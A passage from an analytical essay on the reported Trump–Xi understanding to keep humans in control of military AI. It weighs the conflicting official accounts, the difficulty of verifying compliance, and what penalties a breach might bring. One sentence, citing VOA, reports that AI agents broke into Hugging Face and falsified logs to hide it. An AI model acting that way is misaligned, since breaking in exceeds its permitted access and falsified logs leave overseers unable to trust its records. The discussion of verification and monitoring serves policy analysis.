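| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Have a general order the attack, then let machines choose every target |

An insincere government could accept the loosest version without changing its plans, because generals and presidents already order the start of major operations. Without an agreed text, a rival should assume that the other side will cite the loosest version if accused of a breach. Even the strictest version does not specify how much a person must do to be "involved".

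The White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement before Frudd published his account. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The lack of a text is more striking because the two leaders joined Vladimir Putin that day in issuing a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan used in 1984. All three governments published similar versions, according to Ozimek. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but neither Ozimek nor The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists AI among the declaration's points.

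The declaration did not repeat the Lima statement, though it was an obvious place to do so. Russia, which had not been in Lima, may have objected, or Trump may not have wanted to repeat Biden's words. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, so a written sentence on AI would not have bound anyone, but it would have settled which words Xi had accepted.

### Did Xi accept what Bessent described?

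Bessent may have reported a private exchange accurately, or he may have turned Xi's general phrase into a specific promise. An observer might start by considering the two equally likely. If Xi had accepted the specific promise, an American official would announce it, say, 90% of the time. If Xi had only repeated his general phrase, an official eager to report success might still make the announcement 50% of the time. On these assumptions, Bessent's statement should raise the observer's estimate of the chance of a specific promise from 50% to 64%.

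The Chinese account lowers the estimate. Beijing might leave a specific promise out of its summary 60% of the time even if Xi had made it, to keep its options open, and perhaps 95% of the time if he had not. After both accounts, the observer should be 53% confident, hardly more than at the start. These figures are invented to illustrate how one side's announcement and the other's omission can nearly cancel out.

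Trump claimed on the morning of 24 September that Xi shared his wish to leave super intelligence as it was, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for safeguards at the White House that same day, so Trump's earlier claim is a reason to start from lower odds.

Beijing's silence about Bessent's claim is weak evidence that Xi agreed. A rival government normally has some interest in correcting a false claim about its own military policy, and Beijing could have embarrassed Trump by contradicting Bessent. But both governments were trying to keep relations friendly, and a vague reply would have invited questions about Chinese weapons.

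Bessent, who spoke for the American side, is the lead official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he does not command any weapons. A breach would happen in Pete Hegseth's department. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. An order from Hegseth telling commanders which decisions they must make themselves would be better evidence than Bessent's interview, because commanders could act on it and Congress could ask to see it.

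An unwritten understanding also depends heavily on the people who reached it. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could truthfully say that they had never agreed to anything and that no document bound them.

### Why a breach would be hard to see

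Inspectors under New START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear arms that expired in February 2026, could count missiles and launchers because neither country could build or remove a silo overnight. The Shenzhen understanding concerns who makes a decision, which may depend on a software setting. The same drone running the same software can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it. A government could comply throughout peacetime and change the setting on the first day of a war.

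Even inspectors with unusual access would struggle to detect violations. If State A had 1,000 drone control stations and 5% of them were set to attack automatically, inspectors who examined 20 stations at random would find at least one violation about 64% of the time. If the stations had an hour's warning and a technician could change the setting in one minute, the inspectors would find nothing. State A would also have good reason to refuse them entry, because anyone who can read targeting software can look for ways to defeat it.

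A could instead keep a record of every approval. The record would show that someone had pressed a key, but not that they had thought about the target. Its timings might reveal more. For example, if 20 officers approved 600 strikes in ten minutes, each had an average of 20 seconds per strike. But A would be unlikely to give its wartime records to an enemy, and B might not see the pace of A's attacks until they had begun.

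The records may be false, even without A's knowledge. VOA reported that nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A record of human approvals is useful only if the system it describes cannot alter it.

Researchers have made more progress on how to check rules about very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods. Some use security features built into AI chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary technologies.

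The chip-based methods suit a limit on frontier AI because developers need large data centres to train the most capable models. They are poorly suited to the Shenzhen understanding because a targeting program might run on a single computer in a vehicle. Patell and Guest's 2026 warning about hidden AI systems applies even more strongly to systems that small.

Methods that rely on people may work better for command procedures. An officer ordered to stop approving strikes would know about the change without special equipment. But he would probably go to prison for telling a foreign government, and he might agree with the change. An American officer could at least go to Congress, while a Chinese officer has no comparable independent body to turn to.

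Human control can also weaken without any order to abandon it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim has a reason to shorten each human check a little every year. No single change would look like a breach, and the officers involved might believe they were still in charge.

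If outsiders had only a 5% chance of detecting a breach, A would keep its pledge only if the penalty for exposure were more than 20 times the gain from cheating.

### Who would punish a breach

Many Americans want governments and companies to be careful with AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with AI and national security, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its figure deserves more caution.

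These figures suggest that an American president might lose support by racing ahead recklessly, but they do not show that he would lose more if he had promised not to. Chaudoin's distinction between policy and consistency implies that people who strongly want safety rules would object to a race whether or not he had made a promise. For example, VOA reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to an essay on superintelligence by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development. She would presumably oppose autonomous attacks whatever Bessent had said on CNBC.

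Voters may still help explain why Trump started talking about guardrails. In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters from both parties opposed unchecked data-centre growth, according to KJZZ, and technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. If he was responding to these pressures, Beijing should expect his interest in guardrails to last about as long as they do. It should not conclude that he wants to limit American weapons, since data centres and outages have little to do with who approves a strike.

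Evidence on the weapons themselves is older. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 28 countries around the start of 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that 55% of American and 53% of Chinese respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The figures are similar, but online surveys of this kind reach mostly urban and better-educated people in China. Respondents were also judging the weapons in general, and Horowitz's experiments suggest that Americans are more willing to accept them when a foreign rival has them too.

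Bessent supplied that justification in the same interview when he called Chinese AI models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If the Pentagon later let machines act alone in a major operation, a president could say that Chinese machines were already doing so, and the American public could not check the claim.

Chinese citizens are in an even weaker position because they cannot hold Xi to a promise about military decisions if their own media report only his general remarks on human control. Foreign critics can quote those remarks back at Beijing, but almost any weapon that an officer can switch off would satisfy them.

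America's allies also heard Bessent's account, but they might not mind if Washington broke a promise to China. The Shenzhen trip raised new questions among them about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin, according to The Korea Times. An ally that depends on American forces might be relieved if those forces were faster than Trump had promised. It would have a stronger motive to punish a breach if the machines put its own citizens or soldiers at risk.

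### What changed afterwards

Neither government has visibly become more trusting since Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the race for superintelligence and the understanding on military decisions were "two very different" matters, and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. He also said Washington was curtailing remote access to advanced chips, The Straits Times reported. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such access on 16 November, three days before the two leaders met. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American export controls "economic coercion" on 17 November and referred reporters to that position on 23 November, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

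Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports the view of Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, that Washington wanted both countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. If Chinese officials share this view, they may think Trump sincerely wants to prevent accidents and still expect him to exploit any lead he gains. They would then have no reason to slow their own military programmes.

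These reactions came within nine days of the meeting, too soon to reveal much. If either government had quietly changed its plans, outsiders might have had only a 5% chance of seeing signs of it by then. Someone who thought such a change was 50% likely should therefore still think it about 49% likely after seeing no signs. The silence since Lima is more informative, because both governments have had two years to add detail to a sentence that each had published.

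Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. If the Chinese account of that meeting mentions military decisions, that mention will be better evidence of what Xi accepts than anything Bessent says about Xi's position.
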